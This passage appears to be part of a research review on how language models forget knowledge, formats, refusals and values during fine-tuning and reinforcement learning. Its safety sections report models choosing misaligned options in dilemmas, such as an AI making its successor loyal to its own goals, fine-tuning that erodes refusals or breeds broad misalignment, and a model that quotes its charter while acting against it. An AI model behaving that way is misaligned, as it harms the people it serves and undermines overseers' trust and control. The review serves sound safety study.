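| Mathematics | 4.2 / 19.0 | 7.4 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 22.1 |

After instruction tuning and reasoning training, the models lost the most in culture and knowledge and gained the most in mathematics. But the category names are misleading, so these results don't establish that later training erases facts and builds skills. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories, neither of which tests stored facts. Most of the questions on history, law and geography are in liberal arts, and most of those on medicine and physics are in science and technology. The reasoning model improved in both categories. Harmon and colleagues also grouped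 tests that showed similar trends, which makes the differences between categories look sharper.

The prompts differed too. Models that had only been pretrained saw a few worked examples before each question, while instruction-tuned and reasoning models usually didn't. Worked examples can clarify a vague task, so some of the culture and knowledge losses may come from removing them. OpenThinker3, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, allows a fairer comparison because it started from an instruction-tuned model that received the same kind of prompt. It lost 5.6% of the knowledge questions but gained 20.0%, a large net gain instead of a loss. In culture it still lost 16.4% and gained only 4.0%.

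The gains should be interpreted with the same caution. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after instruction tuning to models following the prompt better, which lets them use knowledge they already had. When reasoning training started from an instruction-tuned model and used little data, mathematics gains were only about 9% to 12%, compared with 22% to 35% for most of the reasoning models trained directly from pretrained models.

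Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, provides better evidence that later training can harm factual knowledge more than skills. Both it and the original model were tested with worked examples. It lost 20.0% of the liberal arts questions and gained 1.6%. In logic, which is closer to its new material, it lost 9.8% and gained 11.9%. Even in mathematics, it lost more than it gained (7.5% against 4.3%), so extra training on a subject didn't guarantee a better score on multiple-choice questions about it.

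Larger models were better protected in some categories than in others. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model lost 10.9% of logic questions, while the 32-billion-weight model lost 4.6%. On culture questions, the larger model lost more (15.2%, compared with 11.7%), but it also had more to lose. As a share of what each model could have lost, the culture losses were about the same, at 21% for the smaller model and 19% for the larger one.

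These comparisons test a model only before and after training, so they show how much it forgot but not how fast. To measure speed, researchers have to test the model repeatedly during training.

### How single facts fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts step by step. They took checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, and resumed pretraining on the original corpus. They added short passages about invented people, places and governments to some batches. A passage appeared either once or ten times at intervals of 100 steps, with the repeats either identical or paraphrased. Ordinary pretraining then continued.

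The researchers had GPT-4 write the passages and 1,800 test sentences, each ending in a phrase that tested what OLMo had learned. Some repeated a sentence from a passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several sentences. The probability of the right phrase jumped soon after the model read a passage and then sank again. To measure the decline, they calculated the share of the gain that remained t steps after the peak:

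share kept = (log-probability after t steps − log-probability before learning) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before learning)

This share fell along a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

change in share kept ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

The constant a was about 0.25 for repeated sentences in the 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens. The logarithm must be to base 10, since the model still kept part of its gain after about a thousand steps. With that base, the model loses 25% of its original gain on a fact between steps 10 and 100, and another 25% between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although a straight line on this kind of plot is a logarithmic curve.

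Nothing about the corpus had changed, so these facts faded without any shift to a new domain. The constant also varied with how the model had learned:

- Identical copies produced a larger gain than paraphrases, but the gain usually faded faster. About 1,000 steps after the last passage, the two were at a similar level.
- What the model could work out by combining sentences rose least at first, but in most comparisons it also faded more slowly, with constants between 0.14 and 0.20.
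- Cutting the batch size to a sixteenth sped up forgetting. The point at which the fitted line reached zero came dozens of times sooner, measured in tokens.
- Longer pretraining made no clear difference. The checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens forgot repeated passages more slowly, but this advantage disappeared when all three checkpoints trained at the same learning rate.

The curve may explain why common facts last longer than rare ones. If a fact comes up again before its last gain has faded, the gains accumulate until the model can state the fact. If the gap is too long, each gain disappears before the next, however long pretraining lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap at which gains still accumulate the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending the fitted lines, so its exact value is uncertain.

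Frequency also affects how well a model first learns a fact. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on invented biographies that appeared between 1 and 27 times. The models recalled the more frequent facts better, and they learned new details about familiar people more readily than facts about strangers. The experiment measured learning, not forgetting, but when a fact starts with a higher probability, that probability can fall further before the model gets the fact wrong.

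Applying the decay constants from Chang and colleagues to well-known facts is risky. They showed their models each invented fact at most ten times, whereas a model's training data may mention the capital of France in thousands of different contexts. Narrow later training can also suppress many facts at once, as Palit and colleagues found with invented people, and a curve for one fact fading during ordinary pretraining wouldn't predict that.

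### When the answer is there but in the wrong form

Some of the largest losses that Harmon and colleagues measured seem to be failures of format. Their instructions were strict. The last line had to contain the word "Answer", a colon and one capital letter, with no extra punctuation. When they read individual responses, they found several ways of breaking this rule:

- Some models trained to reason about code often put their answers inside Python programs.
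- Some refused to give a letter when the options were numbers, and gave the number instead.
- Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

The smaller of two models that Nvidia trained to reason about code lost 17.7% of all questions, and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct lost 21.4%. Harmon and colleagues warn that such results depend heavily on how the software extracts the answer.

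The most extreme case is OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on mathematics. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 28.8% of all questions. On mathematics questions, 17.1% changed from right to wrong and only 6.9% from wrong to right. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have removed that much mathematical ability, so a large part of the drop is probably a failure to answer in the required format.

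Worked examples in the prompt helped the coding models, but they don't always solve this problem. Kalajdzievski cites a study in which models fine-tuned on a task with a particular output format then failed at other tasks, such as answering questions, even with examples in the prompt.

A model may lose an old format quickly because it learns a new one quickly. Every example in a fine-tuning dataset can have the same format, so every training step pushes the model toward it, while any one fact may appear in only a few examples. The loss can still matter little to a user if a clearer prompt brings the old format back.

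### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Refusing harmful requests is the value that researchers test most often, and models can lose it without being trained on harmful examples. Kalajdzievski tested Llama 2 7B chat on 50 harmful requests. The original model refused 32, a version fine-tuned on news articles refused 24, and a version fine-tuned on general instructions refused 16. Both fine-tuned versions used the smallest adapters in the study, and models with adapters of that size forgot the least by the study's main measure.

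The count covers only 32 original refusals and relied on reading the responses by hand. The 95% range for the share of refusals lost is roughly 11% to 43% after the news articles and 32% to 68% after the instructions. The difference between the two is uncertain because these ranges overlap and there was only one model for each dataset. The evidence that refusals declined is stronger, since every change went from refusing to complying. Other studies have also found that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety behavior.

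Reasoning showed the opposite pattern in the same two models. The one trained on news became much worse at the science questions in ARC, while the one trained on instructions kept most of its accuracy. Kalajdzievski's explanation is that the instruction data contain plenty of reasoning but also train the model to do what it's told. If that's right, the same examples helped preserve the model's reasoning while weakening one of its values.

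Results on multiple-choice safety tests are less alarming. In Harmon and colleagues' tests of models trained from instruction-tuned versions, losses in the "safety and truth" category were usually close to the average for all categories. After reasoning training on a small dataset, for example, a 7-billion-weight model lost 7.5% of these questions and 7.7% overall. But this category includes exam questions on law, business ethics and moral disputes, and a model could answer all of those correctly and still help with a harmful request.

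### Late refusals and early dispositions

Llama 2 7B chat learned to refuse requests through safety training that its developers added after pretraining. Refusal training uses relatively few examples to stop a model from doing something it can do. A disposition that appears throughout the human writing used in pretraining may be learned from far more examples and be part of how the model predicts human behavior in general. The ease of weakening refusals therefore doesn't show that such a disposition is equally fragile.

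Several results suggest that early dispositions last longer. In Ji and colleagues' elasticity experiments, models tended to drift back toward pretrained behavior after alignment. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), two other studies found that it is harder for later training to remove behaviors learned in pretraining than the reverse.

The most detailed test is in *Alignment Pretraining*. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the text, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved either well or badly. They trained another model on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

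All the models then went through the same later training, starting with two passes through 2.15 million conversations, or about 4 billion tokens. Next, they trained on 270,000 pairs of responses, learning to favor the better response in each pair. The researchers measured the effect with two-option dilemmas. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own goals.

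The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option on questions with matching synthetic documents. In both columns, the prompt told the model that it was an AI. The last column compares the gap between each model's rate and the ordinary model's rate before and after later training.

| Pretraining text | Before later training | After later training | Share of the difference kept |
|---|---|---|---|
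| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | — |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 70% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Well-behaved AI, mid-training only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Well-behaved AI, at the very end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Badly behaved AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Reversed |
| Badly behaved AI, mid-training only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
| Badly behaved AI, at the very end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

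The good dispositions mostly survived. On questions about scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the model that had read about well-behaved AI throughout kept 87% of its advantage. But these figures depend on the prompt. When the researchers left out the statement that the model was an AI, the same model kept 61% of its advantage on the questions in the table, and the filtered model kept only 30%. The filtered model matters most for the question of human values, because comparing it with the ordinary model measures the effect of text that already existed on the web.

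The bad dispositions survived less well. After later training, the model trained throughout on text about badly behaved AI chose the misaligned option less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. The later training also removed most of the differences in the models' scores for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, so dispositions from pretraining don't always last.

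Two further experiments gave opposite results. In the first, training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions left their rates of misaligned choices about the same. In the second, fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all the models broadly misaligned, and those trained earlier on text about well-behaved AI were no better protected.

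This is good evidence that dispositions can survive ordinary later training. But the 4 billion tokens of conversations were less than 1% of the amount used in pretraining, and the researchers didn't try reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The safety examples in the later training were mainly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, so they put little direct pressure on the dispositions the dilemmas tested. The models were also small by current standards, and the researchers trained only one of each kind.

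### Why some things last longer

How often material appears in training explains much of how well models retain facts, but less of how well they retain values. Training on 5.5 billion synthetic tokens about badly behaved AI left no lasting increase in misaligned choices, whereas 0.5 billion tokens of the same material near the end of training left a small one. For material about well-behaved AI, the effect lasted better with the larger amount, but those models were also trained on it earlier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of amount and timing. Feng and colleagues separated them for ordinary knowledge and found that training on the same amount of text earlier reduced forgetting.

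The results for documents about well-behaved AI suggest that timing matters for values too. Adding the documents at the very end had the strongest immediate effect, reducing misaligned choices to 0.9%, but the rate rose by 13.5 percentage points during later training. It rose by only 3.2 points when the documents were included throughout. Timing doesn't fully explain these results, though, because the effect of adding documents at the very end lasted slightly better than the effect of adding them earlier, during mid-training.

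The content of the new data may matter more than either. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used mid-training to give an 8-billion-weight model compassion for animals. Later training on general helpfulness significantly weakened this value, while training on code preserved it. Reinforcement learning on a different helpfulness dataset also weakened it. The paper suggests that helpfulness competes with compassion for the same internal representations, but it tested only one model and one mid-training corpus.

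Later training that directly conflicts with a learned behavior can overturn it almost at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) studied simulated learners, which are far simpler than language models. The learners were first taught to follow rules of conduct, then trained in a sandbox that pushed them to put the task first. Networks that did not replay earlier experience broke the rules more than 99% of the time after at most five exposures to each situation, at every learning rate tested. A network that replayed all its earlier experience kept following them. When the sandbox came first, two kinds of learner still broke the rules about 10% of the time after 20,000 further rounds of training on good conduct. One of them also replayed all its earlier experience, so part of its rule-breaking may have come from continuing to rehearse what it did in the sandbox.

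Later training can conflict with earlier behavior even when the two involve different subjects. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* that learned to give bad medical advice also behaved worse in situations unrelated to medicine. Something in the new data carried over, perhaps the kind of character the answers implied.

Scoring can make equal changes look very different. Suppose later training lowers the probability of stating a correct fact from 0.95 to 0.75, and the probability of refusing a request from 0.60 to 0.40. If the software records only the model's most probable response, the fact still counts as known but the refusal is no longer recorded. In tests with two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one 50% of the time. The ordinary model's rate of 44.7% before later training may therefore reflect weak preferences or confusion as much as bad values.

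A model can also state a value without acting on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 4 on a charter of principles, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that could be solved by following either the charter or a rival rule. When the model answered without reasoning first, its behavior differed by only 8% from that of a model not trained on the charter, and both ended up making the rival choice more often. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still made the rival choice. A test of factual recall would therefore show the charter as intact even though it had little influence on the model's behavior.

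## Forgetting under reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning bring a model to the same level on a new task, reinforcement learning usually does less damage to the model's other abilities, probably because it trains the model on answers the model already tends to give. However, models trained with reinforcement learning on a series of tasks, or for a long time on one, can still lose abilities, and most of the evidence comes from short runs.

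### Why a model's own answers disturb it less

Suppose a model gives one of four answers to a question. A and B are correct and have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, while C and D are wrong and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. A simple form of reinforcement learning samples many answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest. Four-fifths of the remaining answers are A and one-fifth are B, so training pushes the model toward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Of all the distributions that contain only correct answers, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, with KL(trained ‖ starting) equal to 0.69 nats.

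Supervised fine-tuning trains on answers from outside the model. If the dataset always gave answer B, to which the original model had given a probability of 0.1, the trained model would also be right every time, but its divergence from the original would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. If the dataset instead used a correct answer to which the original model had given a probability of only 0.001, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

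In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal turn this idea into a theorem about policies, meaning the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers. If answers are either right or wrong, reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always succeed. The proof assumes that the set of possible policies has a convenient geometry, which is generally not true for neural networks. It also assumes that each update fits the reweighted probabilities almost exactly.

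Real updates are small steps, which favor answers that are already common. If each of the four answers has its own adjustable score, the first step raises A's score four times as much as B's, so repeated steps can push B's probability toward zero even though B is correct. If A ended up with all the probability, the model would have lost B as a solution, but the divergence would still be only 0.92 nats.

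Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this work under "implicit regularization", meaning that the training method itself limits how much the model changes, without an explicit penalty.

### The KL forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can. Their reinforcement learning based the reward only on success or failure and used no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning on mathematics and chemistry, they used correct solutions written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

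In one study, researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at the same accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, reinforcement learning left the language model's scores on six general benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less probable, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. The researchers compared four methods on chemistry to test whether this explains the difference. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning, while a method that used both right and wrong answers from other sources worked much like supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore came from whether the model generated the answers itself.

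The researchers then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. They used a small network that had learned to recognize digits and items of clothing from 500 images of each. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it got at clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so many different policies could be equally accurate. With about 500 runs and intermediate checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to each candidate:

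| Quantity used to predict forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original model as P | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, trained model as P | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight changes, weighted by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The divergence that best predicts forgetting has the original model as P, whereas the one minimized in the theorem has the trained model as P. The theorem therefore explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model, but the law doesn't quite follow from it.

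The fit was weaker in the language models (R² of 0.71), which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of divergence and accuracy.

If the divergence matters and the training method doesn't, supervised fine-tuning on the right dataset should cause even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the ideal dataset. For each image, they considered the probability distributions that gave only correct answers, found the one closest to the pretrained network's own, and drew labels from it. In the four-answer example, the label would be A in 80% of the examples and B in 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is strong evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the method, but the researchers could run this test only in the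 toy task.

### Fresh answers and separate modes

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found less forgetting under reinforcement learning. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average fall in scores on the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. The table gives these losses in percentage points for the two larger models. Negative values are slight improvements.

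| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
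| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The supervised answers came from a larger Llama model. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference, except for the Llama models on instruction following, so the penalty doesn't explain the result.

Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own answers didn't always prevent forgetting. Chen and colleagues generated correct answers once, from the starting model, and trained on them for two passes. The smallest Llama model still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on MMLU. This is hard to square with the simple explanation that models forget less when the training data is closer to what they already produce, since these answers should be the closest. Perhaps the model learned the exact wording of a fixed set of answers instead of the probabilities behind them. Generating new answers at the start of each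 pass reduced the forgetting to little or none.

Chen and colleagues use a simulation with Gaussian curves to explain when reinforcement learning should help limit forgetting. A curve centered at −3 represents old knowledge, and one centered at 3.5 represents the new task. They measure forgetting as the drop in the model's overlap with the old curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulated supervised training draws samples from the new curve, while simulated reinforcement learning draws them from the model.

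If the model starts as a single curve near the old one, reinforcement learning causes slightly more forgetting than supervised training. By the time the model has learned the new task well, its overlap with the old curve has fallen by 0.70 under reinforcement learning and 0.64 under supervised training. A single curve can't cover both the old curve and the new task, so it has to stretch or move.

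The result changes if the model starts with two curves, one near the old knowledge and a smaller one at 0.5. Reinforcement learning moves the smaller curve to the new task and leaves the other largely in place. Supervised training stretches the smaller curve and then takes probability from the old one, reducing the overlap by 0.12. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore depends on the model having separate peaks of probability, or modes, which a language model probably does, and on one of them being close enough to the new task. When Chen and colleagues increased that distance from 3 units to between 4 and 6, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

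Such comparisons also depend on each method's training target. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), supervised training fits only the new behavior unless its data include old samples, while reinforcement learning has a target that explicitly includes the old behavior. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that differences in forgetting in such a comparison come from the targets as well as the methods. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty has no such target, so this theory gives less reason to expect it to preserve old behavior.

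### Sparse updates

Another proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that its weight updates are sparse, leaving many weights unchanged, while those in supervised fine-tuning are dense.

Shenfeld and colleagues trace this sparsity to rounding. Their models stored weights in bfloat16, a number format with a precision of two or three decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighboring values in this format are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of that size leaves it unchanged. When they repeated the training in float32, a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but the model performed just as well. Every method also changed the weight matrices at full rank, so the updates weren't confined to a few directions.

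Sparsity therefore doesn't seem to explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Rounding might still matter in a very long training run, because updates too small to register in bfloat16 could add up in float32.

### Evidence against the KL law

Chen and colleagues tested the KL law on their smaller models and found only a moderate correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. Some of their results don't fit a single curve. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic produced a divergence of 70.6 nats in the smallest Llama model without any loss on other tasks, while supervised fine-tuning of a small Qwen model on its own MMLU answers produced a divergence of only 3.0 nats and a loss of 14 points. Divergences from different tasks and models may not be comparable, particularly when answers differ in length.

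A retest in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also gave mixed results. On one dataset, a larger divergence was correlated with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics. On another dataset, of biomedical questions, the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six training runs, so the results are weak evidence against the law, but they suggest it isn't universal.

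Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide some support for it. They used reinforcement learning to make five models safer, then used a wide range of settings to fine-tune them on school mathematics problems. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the divergence grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. But larger models kept higher scores, so the same divergence can do different amounts of damage.

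They also found that the reinforcement learning method affects how much a model later forgets. After supervised fine-tuning on code, the benchmark score of a mathematics model trained with the usual method fell from 73.0% to 42.3%. When they changed the reinforcement learning objective to give more weight to a model's worst answers, the score fell only to 64.5%.

The broadest survey of finished models found no clear advantage for reinforcement learning. Harmon and colleagues grouped it with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning because the two caused similar amounts of forgetting. The models differed in starting point, data and settings, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the training method. Still, the advantage may be smaller in practice than in the controlled experiments, where supervised fine-tuning did severe damage that developers would probably try to avoid.

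### What divergence on the new task misses

The KL law uses only prompts from the new task, which makes it practical, because nobody can list everything a pretrained model knows. But it works only if changes on the new task correlate with changes elsewhere, and a small change in answers to mathematics questions doesn't guarantee a small change in answers about medicine or in responses to a dangerous request.

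Average divergence, like pretraining loss, can hide a change that affects few prompts. If a model's probability of refusing a certain kind of request drops from 99% to 1%, the divergence for that choice is 4.5 nats. But the average rises by only 0.0045 nats if one prompt in a thousand contains such a request, and doesn't change if none does.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence should come from old tasks instead. They prove that

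change in average reward on an old task ≤ B × √(H/2 × KL on the old task)

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and KL is the average divergence per token. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives another bound that relies on old prompts. Neither turns divergence on a new task into a guarantee about old ones.

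The bound is also loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, it guarantees that reward falls by no more than 0.1 only if the divergence is below 0.00002 nats per token. A model could drift much further than that without losing any reward.

Luo, Wang and colleagues tested forgetting in practice by training image-and-text models on five tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. The table shows the average accuracy of a model with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms.

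| Training method | Right after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning here too, but still a lot. It also reduced general ability. The model averaged 59.5% on 11 other benchmarks before training, 53.1% after GRPO and 44.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The KL penalty, which the researchers applied only to the current task's data, helped somewhat in this model but not consistently across model sizes.

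Penalizing changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks raised GSPO's final accuracy to 67.3%, while applying the penalty to the same number of randomly chosen weights raised it only to 56.2%.

### Losses during a single run

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at the kind of problem it is being trained on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models on a fixed set of mathematics problems and tested them on similar ones. They measured the success rate of a single attempt and the share of problems a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. The last column shows runs that also replayed the model's earlier correct answers.

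| Model | One attempt: before → after | 64 attempts: before → after | 64 attempts after training with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.5% → 23.1% | 63.6% → 54.0% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.3% → 19.7% | 60.2% → 42.7% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.7% → 34.4% | 77.3% → 68.8% | 75.5% |

The models became more reliable on average but stopped finding solutions they had occasionally found before. Qwen3-8B gained 28.2 points when each problem is scored by its best success rate during training, but it had lost 17.5 of those points by the end.

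Part of the problem is that a model can learn only from answers it still produces. If it solves a problem 2% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. If the success rate falls further, the model may never sample the solution again.

The changing order of the data also contributes to forgetting. Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. In a Llama model trained on code, the drop from each problem's best success rate was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. A KL penalty was less reliable than replay. It limited learning as well as forgetting, and it didn't consistently prevent training from collapsing at high learning rates.

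These losses don't appear in every task. On logic puzzles, standard reinforcement learning raised the share solved within 64 attempts from 76.4% to 98.0%.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a similar decline in an agent trained to fix software bugs. On tasks removed from training before step 350, the agent's average reward fell from roughly 0.95 to 0.85 between steps 350 and 500. The usual training statistics did not show the decline because they covered only tasks still in use.

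Some of the fall in score came from failures to produce correctly formatted output. On one set of tasks, the number of attempts that ended early because of invalid or cut-off output rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each such attempt scores −1, so the increase explains about 0.04 of the 0.10 fall, and the rest may be a loss of skill.

### How long the experiments were

The studies report the amount of training in different ways, so some figures here are estimates based on batch sizes and numbers of prompts. A dash means there is no reliable basis for an estimate.

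| Study | Amount of reinforcement learning | Answers generated | Abilities tested for forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RL's Razor*, language models | One pass through each dataset | 512 per round, no total given | Six general benchmarks |
| Chen and colleagues | Two passes over 10,000–13,000 prompts, about 190–310 steps | 100,000–130,000 | Other tasks, including safety |
| Luo, Wang and colleagues | Five tasks with 22,200 training prompts in total | — | Earlier tasks and 11 benchmarks |
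| Shen and colleagues, logic puzzles | More than 5,500 steps | More than 5.6 million | Similar puzzles |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 500 steps, with tests at 350 and 500 | — | Tasks removed from training |

If answers averaged 500 tokens, the longest runs by Chen and colleagues would have generated about 65 million tokens. The logic-puzzle run was much longer. Its answers were capped at 2,048 tokens, so its first 5,500 steps generated at most about 11.5 billion tokens. But the training set had only 5,000 puzzles, so the model trained on each one about 70 times, and the researchers didn't test whether it lost unrelated knowledge.

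None of these studies varied the amount of reinforcement learning over a wide range while tracking abilities unrelated to the new task. The KL law doesn't fill that gap because it doesn't predict how fast divergence grows. A KL penalty might limit that growth, but some long runs relax the penalty. Shen and colleagues cite work on prolonged reinforcement learning that periodically replaces the penalty's reference model. The penalty then limits only how far the model moves from the latest reference, so the model can keep moving away from the original.

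## Whether the studies contain a ratio at which old behavior is overwritten

None of the studies identifies a ratio of later to original training at which old behavior is overwritten, and several of their results are hard to reconcile with one. At similar ratios, models have lost anything from almost none to most of what researchers measured, depending on the new text, the learning rate and the amount of replay. An experiment that varied the length of each stage independently and tracked old behavior throughout would settle the question, but nobody seems to have run one.

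### What would count as an overwriting ratio

The token ratio is R = D₂/D₁, where D₁ is the number of pretraining tokens and D₂ is the number of later tokens. An overwriting ratio is a value of R below which a behavior survives and above which it disappears. To be useful, it has to stay about the same across model sizes, learning rates, kinds of new text and behaviors. If it were 1 for one model and 0.01 for another, a developer who knew only the token ratio couldn't tell whether a behavior would survive.

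The ratio also has to come from the data and not from someone's choice of cut-off. If forgetting grows in proportion to R^0.3, raising the acceptable increase in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 1 nat makes the calculated ratio about ten times as high, since 2^(1/0.3) is about 10, but the model does not change abruptly at either ratio. A real threshold would be a sudden steepening of the curve, or a point beyond which the model relearns the old behavior no faster than a model that never had it.

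Several other quantities in this literature could be confused with an overwriting ratio. The critical mixture ratio of Gu and colleagues is the share of new text within a single run. The point at which catastrophic overtraining begins is an amount of pretraining, not a ratio of later training to pretraining. Watts and colleagues found a similar point on the loss scale. On three kinds of new data, their 60-million-weight AdamW models became more fragile as pretraining brought the loss down to about 3.43 nats. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) looks for the number of pretraining tokens per weight at which models pretrained with Muon stop having an advantage after fine-tuning. That number falls as models get larger.

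### Testing the law by Béthune and colleagues

The forgetting law by Béthune and colleagues has no term for pretraining tokens, but it can still give a prediction for a fixed token ratio. Every model had about 100 pretraining tokens per weight, so D₁ ≈ 100 × N, and the number of new tokens is D = 100 × R × N. Without replay, the main term of the law becomes

A × D^β / N^α = A × (100 × R)^β × N^(β − α)

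In all 12 domains, α is larger than β, so forgetting depends on model size N as well as on the ratio. N would drop out only if α and β were equal. The gap between them ranges from 0.17 for OpenWebText2 to 0.44 for arXiv papers, so at the same token ratio, a model ten times as large has a main term 1.5 to 2.8 times smaller.

The table shows the formula's predictions at a ratio of 1, calculated with the models' actual pretraining token counts and without the small constant E.

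| New text | β − α | Rise at 41 million weights | Rise at 1.27 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | −0.30 | 16.9 nats | 4.9 nats |
| GitHub code | −0.28 | 3.1 nats | 1.0 nats |
| arXiv papers | −0.44 | 2.9 nats | 0.56 nats |
| OpenWebText2 | −0.17 | 0.25 nats | 0.13 nats |
| Wikipedia | −0.43 | 0.21 nats | 0.05 nats |

These numbers are only an illustration, because they lie far outside the range of the experiments. A ratio of 1 means 5.1 billion new tokens for the smallest model and 100 billion for the largest, which is 170 and 3,300 times as many as in the largest fine-tuning dataset. Extrapolating this far gives an implausible result for mathematics problems, where the formula predicts that the smallest model's loss would be much higher than the 10.4 nats it would get by guessing at random.

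The same calculation can also give the number of new tokens needed for a given amount of forgetting. On arXiv papers, the smallest model's main term reaches 0.5 nats after about 15 million new tokens, which is 0.3% of its pretraining and within the fitted range. The largest model would need about 70 billion tokens, or 70% of its pretraining. Even if the second figure is wrong by a factor of ten, the two models reach 0.5 nats at different ratios of new tokens to pretraining tokens.

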